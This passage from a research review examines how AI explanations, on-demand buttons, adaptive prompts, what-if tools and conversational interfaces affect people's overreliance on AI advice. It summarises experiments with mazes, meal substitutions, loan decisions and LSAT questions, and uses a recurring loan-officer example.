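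*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from a correct decision. Accepting the answer takes almost no effort, so people check only when checking is easy or a correct decision matters a lot to them. On this account, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because reading them takes about as much work as doing the task alone.

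To test this, they asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only its suggestion, while the others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

The highlights reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Tracing a highlighted route through a large maze is much easier than searching for the exit, whereas a small maze is easy to solve without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a benefit in medium mazes, so the highlights had to save more effort than they thought before overreliance fell.

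They then varied how hard the explanations were to check. A written list of moves such as "left, up, right" takes more work to follow than a highlighted route, and a change of color where the route crosses a wall makes the mistake easier to see. Overreliance fell further when explanations took less effort to check. In another study, overreliance also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

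Vasconcelos and colleagues don't give a formula for the decision to check, but a simple version shows what their account implies about optional explanations. An officer who would otherwise accept the recommendation should open the explanation if:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the officer's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that the explanation would expose the mistake, L is what avoiding the mistake is worth to the officer, and c is the effort of reading. Suppose the officer would spend 60 minutes to avoid a bad decision, thinks the AI is wrong on 5% of files, and expects an explanation to expose half of its mistakes. Opening the explanation is then worth 1.5 minutes, so the officer will skip it if reading it takes two. An officer who thinks the AI is wrong on 10% of files will read it, because opening it is then worth three minutes.

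If officers estimate these quantities well, there is a good case for letting them choose, because they can skip explanations for routine files and spend their time on doubtful ones. But an officer who trusts the AI too much will underestimate p and skip the explanations that might have corrected that trust. L is also the officer's own stake in the decision, which may be much smaller than the applicant's.

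The formula gives no reason to expect a button alone to reduce overreliance, because a button adds a click without changing the value of reading, compared with an explanation that is already on the screen. But showing an explanation doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read the explanations in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

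People may also stop checking once they have an explanation that seems good enough. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people could inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a claim. They used the evidence less when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save effort unless the explanation is persuasive and wrong.

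Mazes are an unusually favorable case for explanations because anyone who follows the route can see whether it crosses a wall. A loan officer who reads that an applicant lost 15 points for a short time in the job can't tell from this whether the employment date is correct. The officer would have to suspect the date and then call the employer, so d is lower and c is higher than in a maze.

### When a button hides the advice too

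In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test of on-demand help, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) examined whether "cognitive forcing" would reduce overreliance. Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgments so that they think harder. For each picture of a meal, 199 online participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to remove, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. Each choice had about ten options.

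A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed possible replacements with their flavor similarity and the carbohydrates each would save. In two ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also warned them when the AI was uncertain. There were three forcing designs:

- In the on-demand design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation.
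- In the update design, people decided alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- In the wait design, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation.

A further group of answers came from people working without AI. Each participant used two designs. On the meals the AI got wrong, the results were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
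| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI on what to remove | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on both choices | not applicable | 30% | 26% |

The drop from 64% to 48% was statistically significant, but the drop from 30% to 26% was not. Even with the forcing designs, people caught far fewer of these errors than people who had no AI.

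Across all the meals, people using the forcing designs did about as well as those using the ordinary ones, making both choices correctly 33% of the time compared with 35%. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, they removed the right ingredient on those meals 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise note that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and incorrect advice.

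These figures pool all three forcing designs, so the on-demand design alone may have reduced overreliance by more or less than 16 points. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, but a real difference could have gone undetected.

A bigger problem in applying the result to explanations is that the button hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation, so anyone who hadn't clicked was working without AI. Any benefit of the on-demand design could have come from people forming their own opinion before they saw the AI's. A loan officer who already sees "refuse" on the screen and can only choose whether to see the reasons doesn't get that chance.

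People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary designs, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. Average trust and preference were only slightly lower for the forcing designs, and those differences were not significant. Forcing designs are often described as effective but unpopular, and the stronger evidence for that trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong.

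Buçinca and colleagues also looked at need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They split participants at the median and concluded that forcing mainly helped high scorers. On the meals the AI got wrong, high scorers made both choices correctly 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For low scorers, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. But both groups improved significantly at choosing what to remove, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers, so the gap between the groups depends on the measure.

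Later work gives little support for designing around this trait. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared four kinds of on-demand explanation in a task using data on job applicants. One explained the individual recommendation, another gave statistics about the training data, a third combined the individual explanation with an account of how the model works overall, and the fourth combined information about the data and the model. The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance, whether people scored high or low on need for cognition or on two measures of curiosity. People who scored higher on one of the curiosity measures asked for help less often. In a separate study of loan approvals, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between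 people with high and low need for cognition.

Comparing the four kinds of explanation suggests that a bank with an on-demand system is unlikely to gain much by replacing one kind with another. The comparison can't show whether a button is better or worse than automatic display, because all four kinds were on demand.

### Why requesters differ from everyone else

In an experiment, Cau and Spano found that people who requested help were less confident, and they suggest that seeking support may undermine confidence. But people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to ask.

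The same difficulty affects *Passing the Buck to AI*, a larger study by Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025). They asked 810 volunteers to imagine preparing a nutrition pamphlet for an organization that works on children's health. Each person judged whether ten statements, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two", were facts or myths. One button revealed ChatGPT's answer, and a second then revealed its explanation. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance so that six were right and four were wrong.

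On average, people looked at the AI's answer for 30% of the statements and its explanation for 23%, so they opened the explanation about three-quarters of the times they saw an answer. It seems they were more reluctant to seek advice than to open the explanation once they had an answer, at least among volunteers who had come to learn about their own decision-making style.

| | Looked at the AI's answer | Did not look |
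|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 90% | 84% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 23% | 57% |

Accuracy was 34 points lower when people looked at wrong advice, but the advice may not have caused all of that difference. People chose when to look, and they probably looked more often when they found a statement difficult. They might have done worse on those statements even without advice.

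A loan officer's choice of when to open an explanation could even make a helpful explanation look harmful. Suppose the AI is wrong on a set of files, and without explanations the officer would decide 40% of the hard files and 80% of the easy ones correctly. The officer opens the explanation only on the hard files, where it raises accuracy to 50%. Accuracy would then be 50% on files with an opened explanation and 80% on the rest, although the explanation improved the officer's decisions.

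Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain everything Mei and colleagues found. People who looked at the AI's wrong answers were right only 23% of the time, whereas guessing between fact and myth would have made them right about half the time. Either the advice misled many of them, or they tended to look at answers for statements they already had wrong beliefs about. The figures also cover people who opened the AI's answer, so they don't isolate the effect of its explanation.

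A better experiment would randomly give some officers a button that opens an explanation and others no explanation, then compare everyone in each group, including officers who never click. Suppose officers with the button decide 62% of files correctly, those without it decide 60% correctly, and those with the button open explanations on a quarter of their files. If the button has no effect unless pressed, explanations improve accuracy by an average of 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 percentage points on the files where officers choose to open them. A third group that always sees explanations would show whether giving officers the choice is better than automatic display. All three groups would need to see the AI's recommendation at the same point.

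Mei and colleagues' findings are more useful for showing who asks. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about "buckpassing", the tendency to leave decisions to other people, were more likely to look at the AI's answer, spent less time on its explanations, and said they relied on the AI more. Those who scored higher on vigilance, the tendency to gather information carefully before deciding, spent more time on the explanations. A high request rate may therefore come partly from people who want someone else to decide, and a bank that only counts clicks could mistake it for careful checking.

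### Explanations people avoid or undervalue

Reading an explanation can have drawbacks besides the effort it takes. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private US lender issuing real $10,000 loans. The main experiment had 2,512 online participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). Participants compared two unemployed borrowers, one that the AI had rated low risk and one it had rated high risk, and could choose whether to see the prediction and an explanation of it.

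The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1 if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports that participants offered the repayment bonus were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations and were also more likely to seek predictions.

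They seem to have avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. The difference between the two bonus groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details. When explanations showed that the AI penalized borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. An officer paid for repayment therefore has a reason to leave the explanation closed, even if opening it takes one click. A rule requiring the officer to view the explanation would serve the applicant better.

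Chan also tested whether people recognize when an explanation would be useful to them. The registration for this second experiment, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), gives a planned sample of 1,000. Participants predicted whether a loan applicant whom the AI had labeled high risk had repaid, and bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid what the explanation was worth to them. They bid once before and once after a private note told them that the applicant's two-year employment gap had been for an accredited training program.

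The note should have made the explanation more valuable. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. If the gap appeared in the explanation, a participant who had read the note would have good reason to reject the label. If something else appeared instead, the note would be irrelevant. Without the explanation, the participant couldn't tell whether the note mattered.

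Instead, bids fell by 25.6% after people read the note. They rose by 23.7% when Chan first gave people a short guide to how the two pieces of information were related. Everyone bid in the same order, so some of the fall might have come from bidding a second time, but order alone can't explain why the guided participants bid more.

This is a serious problem with leaving the choice to users. An officer who knows that an applicant's employer recently changed its name has private information that makes an explanation worth opening, because it would show whether the six months on file led to the refusal. Chan's result suggests that the officer may already feel well informed and skip it. People can misjudge d in the formula even when they have strong reasons to want the right answer. The guide's effect also suggests a simple remedy, such as a note beside the button saying "Open this if you know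 something about the applicant that isn't in the file."

### Letting the software choose the moment

If people skip explanations when they most need them, software could decide when to show one. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. For each of 30 problems, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

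Trust strongly predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the software add an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested each addition separately against always or never showing the same text, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each group. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% compared with no explanation, and improved accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Always showing explanations helped less, and constant supporting explanations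 made doctors less accurate.

In a further experiment, lay people used a real language model, Llama 3.1, instead of a simulated AI. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Because the questions had only two possible answers, these figures convert directly into the measures used earlier. RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.56 at low trust and RSR rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at high trust, whereas few other interventions have improved both measures.

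The explanations may not have caused all of the improvement. In the experiment with supporting explanations, people had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision whenever an explanation appeared. Srinivasan and Thomason found elsewhere that a ten-second pause reduced overreliance when trust was high, even without an explanation. A language model wrote the explanations for the simulated AI's answers, so they were arguments about the question and could not show how a model had reached its answer. No group could choose when to see explanations, so the experiments don't show that the software chose better than users would have.

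The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason asked after every problem, which a bank could hardly do for every loan. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from the AI's and the user's past answers, but none worked well. They scored at most 0.5 on F1, a measure of detection on which 1 is perfect. If the software flagged as many low-trust moments as occurred, a score of 0.5 would mean that half of its flags were false alarms and that it missed half of the real moments.

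Such mistakes could give an officer who already trusts the AI too much another argument for accepting its recommendation. Even a correct reading of trust isn't enough, because low trust may be justified. If the AI has been making mistakes about applicants from one company, an explanation meant to restore the officer's trust could lead them to drop a sound suspicion. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that software should ideally compare a user's trust with how trustworthy the AI is. Their participants could make that comparison themselves because they learned the right answer after every problem. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

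Other researchers have software learn which kind of help works for each person. Srinivasan and Thomason describe a system by Bhatt and colleagues that uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and increasingly picks what has worked in similar situations. It might learn to show one officer only a recommendation and another a recommendation with an explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason object that the system assumes a person's responses to each kind of help stay the same, when experience with the AI changes the person's trust and therefore their responses.

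*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Buçinca and colleagues, describes a system that learns a policy from records of past interactions, so it doesn't have to experiment on people while they work. According to Srinivasan and Thomason, the system adapts its help to the user's need for cognition. This trait is easier to establish than momentary trust because a short questionnaire can measure it in advance, but given the mixed results above, it is uncertain how much adapting to it would help.

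A learned policy also needs a definition of success. If a bank rewards the software only for accurate decisions, the software may learn to show whatever makes officers agree with the AI, because the AI is usually right. The bank could give extra weight to catching the AI's mistakes, but it would need past cases in which the AI is known to have been wrong.

Software could avoid some of the guesswork by responding to what it can detect. If officers record a decision before seeing the recommendation, the software could open the explanation whenever the two disagree. This wouldn't require estimating anyone's trust, but it would miss files where the officer and the AI make the same mistake, so officers would still need a button to open the explanation in those cases.

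## Do what-if tools and conversations improve reliance?

Editing a case lets a loan officer test a hypothesis about the model. Suppose the officer suspects the model refused an applicant because the file shows only six months in the job. The applicant scores 40, and the model approves anyone who scores at least 50. The officer changes six months to ten years, and the score rises to 58, so the refusal depended on that entry. If the employer confirms the applicant has worked there for ten years, the officer has a good reason to overrule the recommendation.

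This kind of test can mislead. Changing six months to two years might raise the score only to 46. If the tool shows only "refuse" or "approve", the officer would see no change and could wrongly conclude that time in the job doesn't matter. The officer also needs to pick an edit that could prove the suspicion wrong. An officer who likes the applicant might raise the income, the time in the job and the credit score together until the model approves, but this shows only that the model would approve a stronger applicant.

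### What-if editing in three prediction tasks

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether editing cases helps people make better decisions with an AI. They used three tasks, each with about 1,300 online workers. Two used records of US defendants. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in the other, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, people read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

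Half of the cases were unlike the AI's training data. The models for the defendant tasks were trained only on people aged at least 25 or 26, and the profession model only on longer biographies. Liu and colleagues expected the AI to make more mistakes on younger defendants and shorter biographies, and people to be better at noticing those mistakes.

| Task | AI, familiar cases | People alone, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
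|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The static explanation showed the AI's prediction and used color to mark which features counted for or against it. The interactive version added sliders and menus for editing a defendant's details, or the option to delete words from a biography, and updated the prediction after each change. It also listed the weight the model gave each feature.

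In both defendant tasks, but not in the profession task, people who could edit cases were more likely than those with static explanations to call the AI's help useful. But they were not significantly more accurate in any of the three tasks, and they followed wrong predictions just as readily. In the release task, people who could edit throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group, although the difference from static explanations was not significant.

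The interactive groups had more information and spent longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7. If anything, this should have helped them, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence against a benefit from interactivity than it would be if both groups had the same information.

In the release task, people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. At least part of this drop must come from the cases themselves rather than from people spotting the AI's mistakes, because the answers of a group that never saw the predictions also matched the wrong ones less often.

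Editing may also have strengthened people's biases. When Liu and colleagues asked which features most influenced their decisions, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offense in the release task, and less likely to name prior convictions. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race was one of the three features most closely correlated with reoffending in that dataset, so naming it had some basis in the data. Still, a menu that lets people change a defendant's race and see the prediction change could draw attention to race, even if the designers meant it to expose discrimination.

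In a pilot with 15 students, participants either hardly touched the controls or played with them at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added a video example of how to use the controls and a reminder that counted how often people had used them. Accuracy still did not improve. These additions fell short of Kölmel and colleagues' recommendation to tell users what each control can help them find out, because a user could learn from a video how to move the age slider and still not know which suspicion to test.

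### How a chat system answers a question

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe an influential early system for turning a user's question into a computation. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language, the software runs the command, and a prewritten template presents the result. In the loan example, the translations might look like this:

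| The officer's question | Command | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model refuse this applicant? | explain | Scores how much each feature mattered |
| What would have changed the decision? | cfe | Searches for counterfactuals |
| What if the applicant had ten years in the job? | change, then predict | Edits the case and runs the model again |
| When does the model get applicants like this wrong? | mistakes | Looks for patterns in the model's past errors |

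The user can limit a question to a group, such as applicants over 30, and then ask "what about the younger ones?" because other commands retrieve the previous question's settings.

TalkToModel can generate only commands that follow the rules of its programming language, so its commands always run, but they can still answer the wrong question. On reworded test questions, the best version produced exactly the right command 64% of the time for a credit dataset, 66% for a dataset on reoffending and 77% for one on diabetes. An officer who asks about one feature and gets a correct answer about another may not notice.

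When a user asks which features mattered, TalkToModel also chooses the explanation method, unless the user names one. It runs SHAP and four versions of LIME, then checks each result by making small random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest. If those features really matter, the prediction should move a lot. The score for an explanation is:

faithfulness = Σₖ average of |f(x) − f(x with noise added to the top k features)|

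Here f(x) is the model's prediction for the original case, and the sum runs from k = 1 to half the number of features. Suppose one explanation ranks income first and another ranks debt first. If small changes to income move the prediction by 0.04 on average and equal changes to debt move it by 0.01, the top feature adds more to the first explanation's total than to the second's. The system shows the explanation with the highest total.

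The system makes this choice for a clear purpose, and few loan officers could make it well. But the command for explaining a prediction has no setting for the comparison group. An officer can ask TalkToModel to use SHAP but can't use this command to compare the applicant with people who were narrowly approved for a loan.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel, a chat tool, with a popular open-source dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning. Participants tried to answer questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. Healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with the chat and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. Overall, they answered about 79% of all questions correctly with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. People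 also answered about twice as fast with the chat.

Participants found answers faster, but they received no recommendations to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether finding answers faster would help them catch the model's mistakes.

Weaknesses in the dashboard may also explain some of the benefit. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with it came from two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, used the same dashboard and asked five people with healthcare backgrounds which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four answered correctly with a chat, but with the dashboard all five gave the feature that mattered most across all patients, which the dashboard displayed next to the individual explanation. A clearer layout might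 fix this without a chat.

### Loan decisions with five interfaces

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, measured reliance directly. They had 306 online participants decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI was right about seven of the ten. Participants worked with one of five interfaces:

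- One showed the recommendation with no explanation.
- A dashboard offered five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a what-if tool.
- A guided chat offered the same five through buttons and menus, and required people to view at least two.
- A second guided chat also steered people toward the three features they had said influenced their first decision.
- A chat agent built on GPT-4 let people type any question, chose among the five kinds of explanation, and wrote up the results in its own words.

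| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Guided chat | Chat built around the user's criteria | GPT-4 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR (switched to right advice) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (held out against wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
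| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

All four explanation interfaces made people much worse at rejecting wrong advice. RSR was about half as high with the dashboard as with no explanation, and significantly lower still with the GPT-4 agent. This barely showed in accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups because people also accepted more of the AI's correct advice. Accepting every recommendation would have given 70% accuracy, higher than any group's average.

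The evidence that people accepted more correct advice is weaker. Only the guided chat had a significantly higher RAIR than no explanation. The overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, above the threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The p-value for the fall in RSR was well below that threshold.

People using the GPT-4 agent spent almost three times as long as those with no explanation and were about as accurate. They also did worst on what He and colleagues call objective feature understanding, which compares the three features a person says influenced their decision with the features that mattered most to the model. This is an odd test of understanding, because an officer who knows exactly what the model relies on, and thinks it is wrong, would score low. The result shows that people who used the agent based their decisions on different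 features from the model's, yet they accepted nearly all of its wrong advice.

The paper's results did not support its hypothesis about understanding, and trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats. The abstract is more favorable to the chats, stating that the conversational interface can bring better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

He and colleagues preregistered four conditions, publicly recording their plans before collecting data, and added the GPT-4 agent later. They recruited the agent's 61 users for a follow-up, so differences between the agent and the other interfaces could partly reflect differences between the participants. The agent's low RSR is striking, but it needs a replication with all the groups recruited together.

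The finding about explanation interfaces in general is better supported because participants were randomly assigned to the first four conditions. But it depends on only three wrong recommendations, which were the same for everyone. If the explanations for those three were unusually convincing, the experiment would overestimate the harm.

The experiment can't show that giving people control caused the overreliance. The group without control also had no explanations, so the difference could have come from the explanations. A fixed page showing the same attributions and counterfactuals might have caused as much overreliance. Comparing the dashboard with the guided chats comes closer to isolating the form of interaction, since both offered the same five kinds of explanation. The differences in RSR between them were small and not significant.

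Comparing the agent with the guided chats has a similar problem, because the agent's users looked at a different mix of explanations. On average, each person viewed charts of a feature's general effect 3.6 times with the agent, compared with about 14 times in the guided chats. Some people also asked the agent for its opinion of the applicant, and a person who is already unsure could easily treat the reply as a second recommendation.

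None of the five kinds of explanation described where the model tends to go wrong. TalkToModel's "mistakes" command does, and it would have been more relevant to the decision these participants faced. If an officer learns that the model has been wrong about most applicants who recently changed jobs, they have a reason to doubt this refusal. Knowing that six months in the job took 15 points off the score only explains why the model refused.

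### Did people only think they understood?

He and colleagues suggest that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described this tendency to overestimate one's own understanding. People often discover it only when they try to explain something step by step, such as how a zipper works. Similarly, a loan officer who has looked through several charts may feel that they understand the model and accept a recommendation they couldn't defend.

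This is plausible, but He and colleagues inferred the illusion from the pattern of reliance rather than measuring it. They could have measured it by asking people to rate their understanding of the model before and after trying to predict or explain its behavior. A drop in the ratings would have revealed the illusion.

Their data allow some indirect checks of the theory. People who said the explanations had improved their understanding of the features tended to have lower RSR, with a correlation of −0.29, which fits the theory. However, the correlation for objective feature understanding was almost the same, at −0.30. If a false sense of understanding were the problem, real understanding should have protected people, and there is no sign that it did. The objective measure's flaws make this hard to interpret, because people whose priorities match the model's will tend to agree with it.

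The trust ratings don't fit the theory well either. People who used the GPT-4 agent were the least likely to resist wrong advice, but their average trust in the AI was slightly lower than in the other explanation groups, not higher, as the theory would suggest. The difference was not significant.

Persuasion is a simpler explanation. When the AI recommends refusing a good applicant, the interface supplies reasons for the refusal and nothing comparable for the officer's original decision. The officer may follow the recommendation because the reasons seem good, even without any false beliefs about how the model works. This could also explain why the agent did the most harm, since it presented the reasons in fluent prose and could respond to doubts.

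An experiment could separate these explanations by having some participants predict what the model would do with an edited application before seeing the result. Participants who expect a higher income to reverse the refusal, and find that it doesn't, would learn that they understand the model less well than they thought. If the illusion causes overreliance, they should become better at resisting wrong advice. If persuasion causes it, the exercise should make less difference, because the arguments for the recommendation would be just as convincing. A what-if tool could also ask for a prediction before each edit takes effect.

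### When follow-up questions help

The best evidence for conversation comes from a study in which a person secretly played the chatbot. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, showed 120 people how three image classifiers had labeled the same five pictures. All three gave the same labels, but heatmaps or highlighted regions showed that they relied on different parts of the pictures. For example, one might recognize a cat by its head and body, while another relied partly on the background. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures.

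Half of the participants then chatted about an explanation with what they believed was an AI system, but a machine-learning expert wrote the replies. The other half had 15 minutes to study the explanation on their own. Everyone then repeated the original test.

| Share of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, studying alone | 37% | 40% |
| Heatmaps, with conversation | 82% | 92% |
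| Heatmaps, studying alone | 81% | 79% |

Conversation also raised people's ratings of their own understanding and their trust in the explanations. Their choices improved too, so the feeling of understanding was at least partly justified here.

The participants' questions suggest why. Most were about the basics of machine learning and how the explanation methods work. Few people had the background to understand a LIME explanation, and looking at one for 15 more minutes did not give them that background. A conversation might also help a loan officer who has never heard of reference groups, although a short lesson before using the tool could have a similar effect. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from being able to ask questions, because the people who chatted also received information that the others did not.

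The results also don't extend easily to reliance. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so people could succeed by learning to recognize a sensible explanation. That habit could be dangerous in a bank, where refusing a loan because of low income and a short time in the job would look sensible even if the recorded employment date were wrong.

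Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to separating the effect of conversation from that of information. They asked 42 people with decision-making jobs to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately poor model. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a chat assistant built on an OpenAI language model about the charts, while the other had written answers to common questions. In a practice round, the model was badly wrong on half the cases, and participants learned the correct figures. They then made new predictions without the chat or written answers.

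| Average result | Chat assistant | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error in rentals predicted (the model's own error was 121) | 101 | 98 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct |

Both groups did better than the model, but no difference between the groups was significant. With about 21 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a fairly large advantage for the chat. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change this result substantially. Participants also made only modest use of the help offered, so the experiment is better evidence about having a chat assistant available than about using one heavily.

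It is also unclear whether explanations helped anyone beat the model, because participants had seen the correct answers for 16 practice cases and already knew something about when people ride bicycles. Loan officers rarely get such quick feedback, so they would have to depend more on the explanations.

### Does a fluent answer reflect the model?

A language model's explanation of another model's decision can be clear and convincing without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable people find an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in the output and hide the reasons for the model's mistakes.

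How much can go wrong depends on what the language model is allowed to write. In TalkToModel, it only translates the question, and templates report the results. In *Explanation Navigator*, the language model chooses from a fixed set of explanation methods, because asking it to generate the values would risk fabricated explanations. The GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment had more freedom. It ran established explanation methods and then elaborated on their results. Suppose an attribution shows that a short time in the job took 15 points off an applicant's score. A template would report the 15 points, while an agent might add that frequent job changes suggest financial instability. That sounds reasonable but may have nothing to do with how the scoring model reached its result.

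Barbu and colleagues went furthest to prevent this. Their language model requests a computation and tells the user what it is about to do, but it never receives the result. Separate software displays the numbers, so the language model can't alter or embellish them. The design also keeps patients' records away from the company that runs the language model. But the assistant can't help a confused user interpret the numbers, and Zhang and colleagues' participants seem to have needed that kind of help.

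A language model that is kept away from the results can still request the wrong ones. Barbu and colleagues tested six recent language models on sample conversations, and they took the right action 72% to 90% of the time. When the user didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes picked the first or second one in the records without notifying the user. The same error in a bank would give the officer an accurate explanation of a different applicant's refusal. Showing the applicant's name and the exact computation beside every answer would make this error easier to catch.

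Users can also confuse the model that makes the predictions with the one that runs the chat. When Barbu and colleagues asked what kind of model was predicting heart disease, one of the five participants named Gemini, the language model running the chat. The predictions came from a simple decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake could trust or distrust the predictions based on how articulate the chat is rather than how good the prediction model is.

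A written explanation can still improve decisions if readers can check its reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, in which the AI was right 60% of the time.

| Help given with the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for the answers | 47.0% |
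| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, both the highest rates for any form of help. This is the opposite of what happened with the GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment, and a strong reason not to conclude that fluent explanations always increase overreliance.

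The difference may come from what readers could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can find flaws in an explanation by comparing each step with the text. The explanation can help even if the AI reached its answer in some other way, because it is also an argument about the question. A loan file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay, and it may contain an error, such as a wrong employment date, that the officer can't find by checking the explanation's reasoning. Even on the LSAT, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

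These LSAT figures also come from people who read explanations without controlling them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) similarly tests text that a language model writes for the user, working from images of explanation charts that the text accompanies. It measures how well people feel they understand the charts and how much they trust them. The loan experiment showed that people can feel well informed and still follow wrong advice. A yoked experiment, in which a second group reads the first group's chats, could test whether steering a current language model helps people reject wrong recommendations.

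## What happens when explanations follow the user's own criteria?

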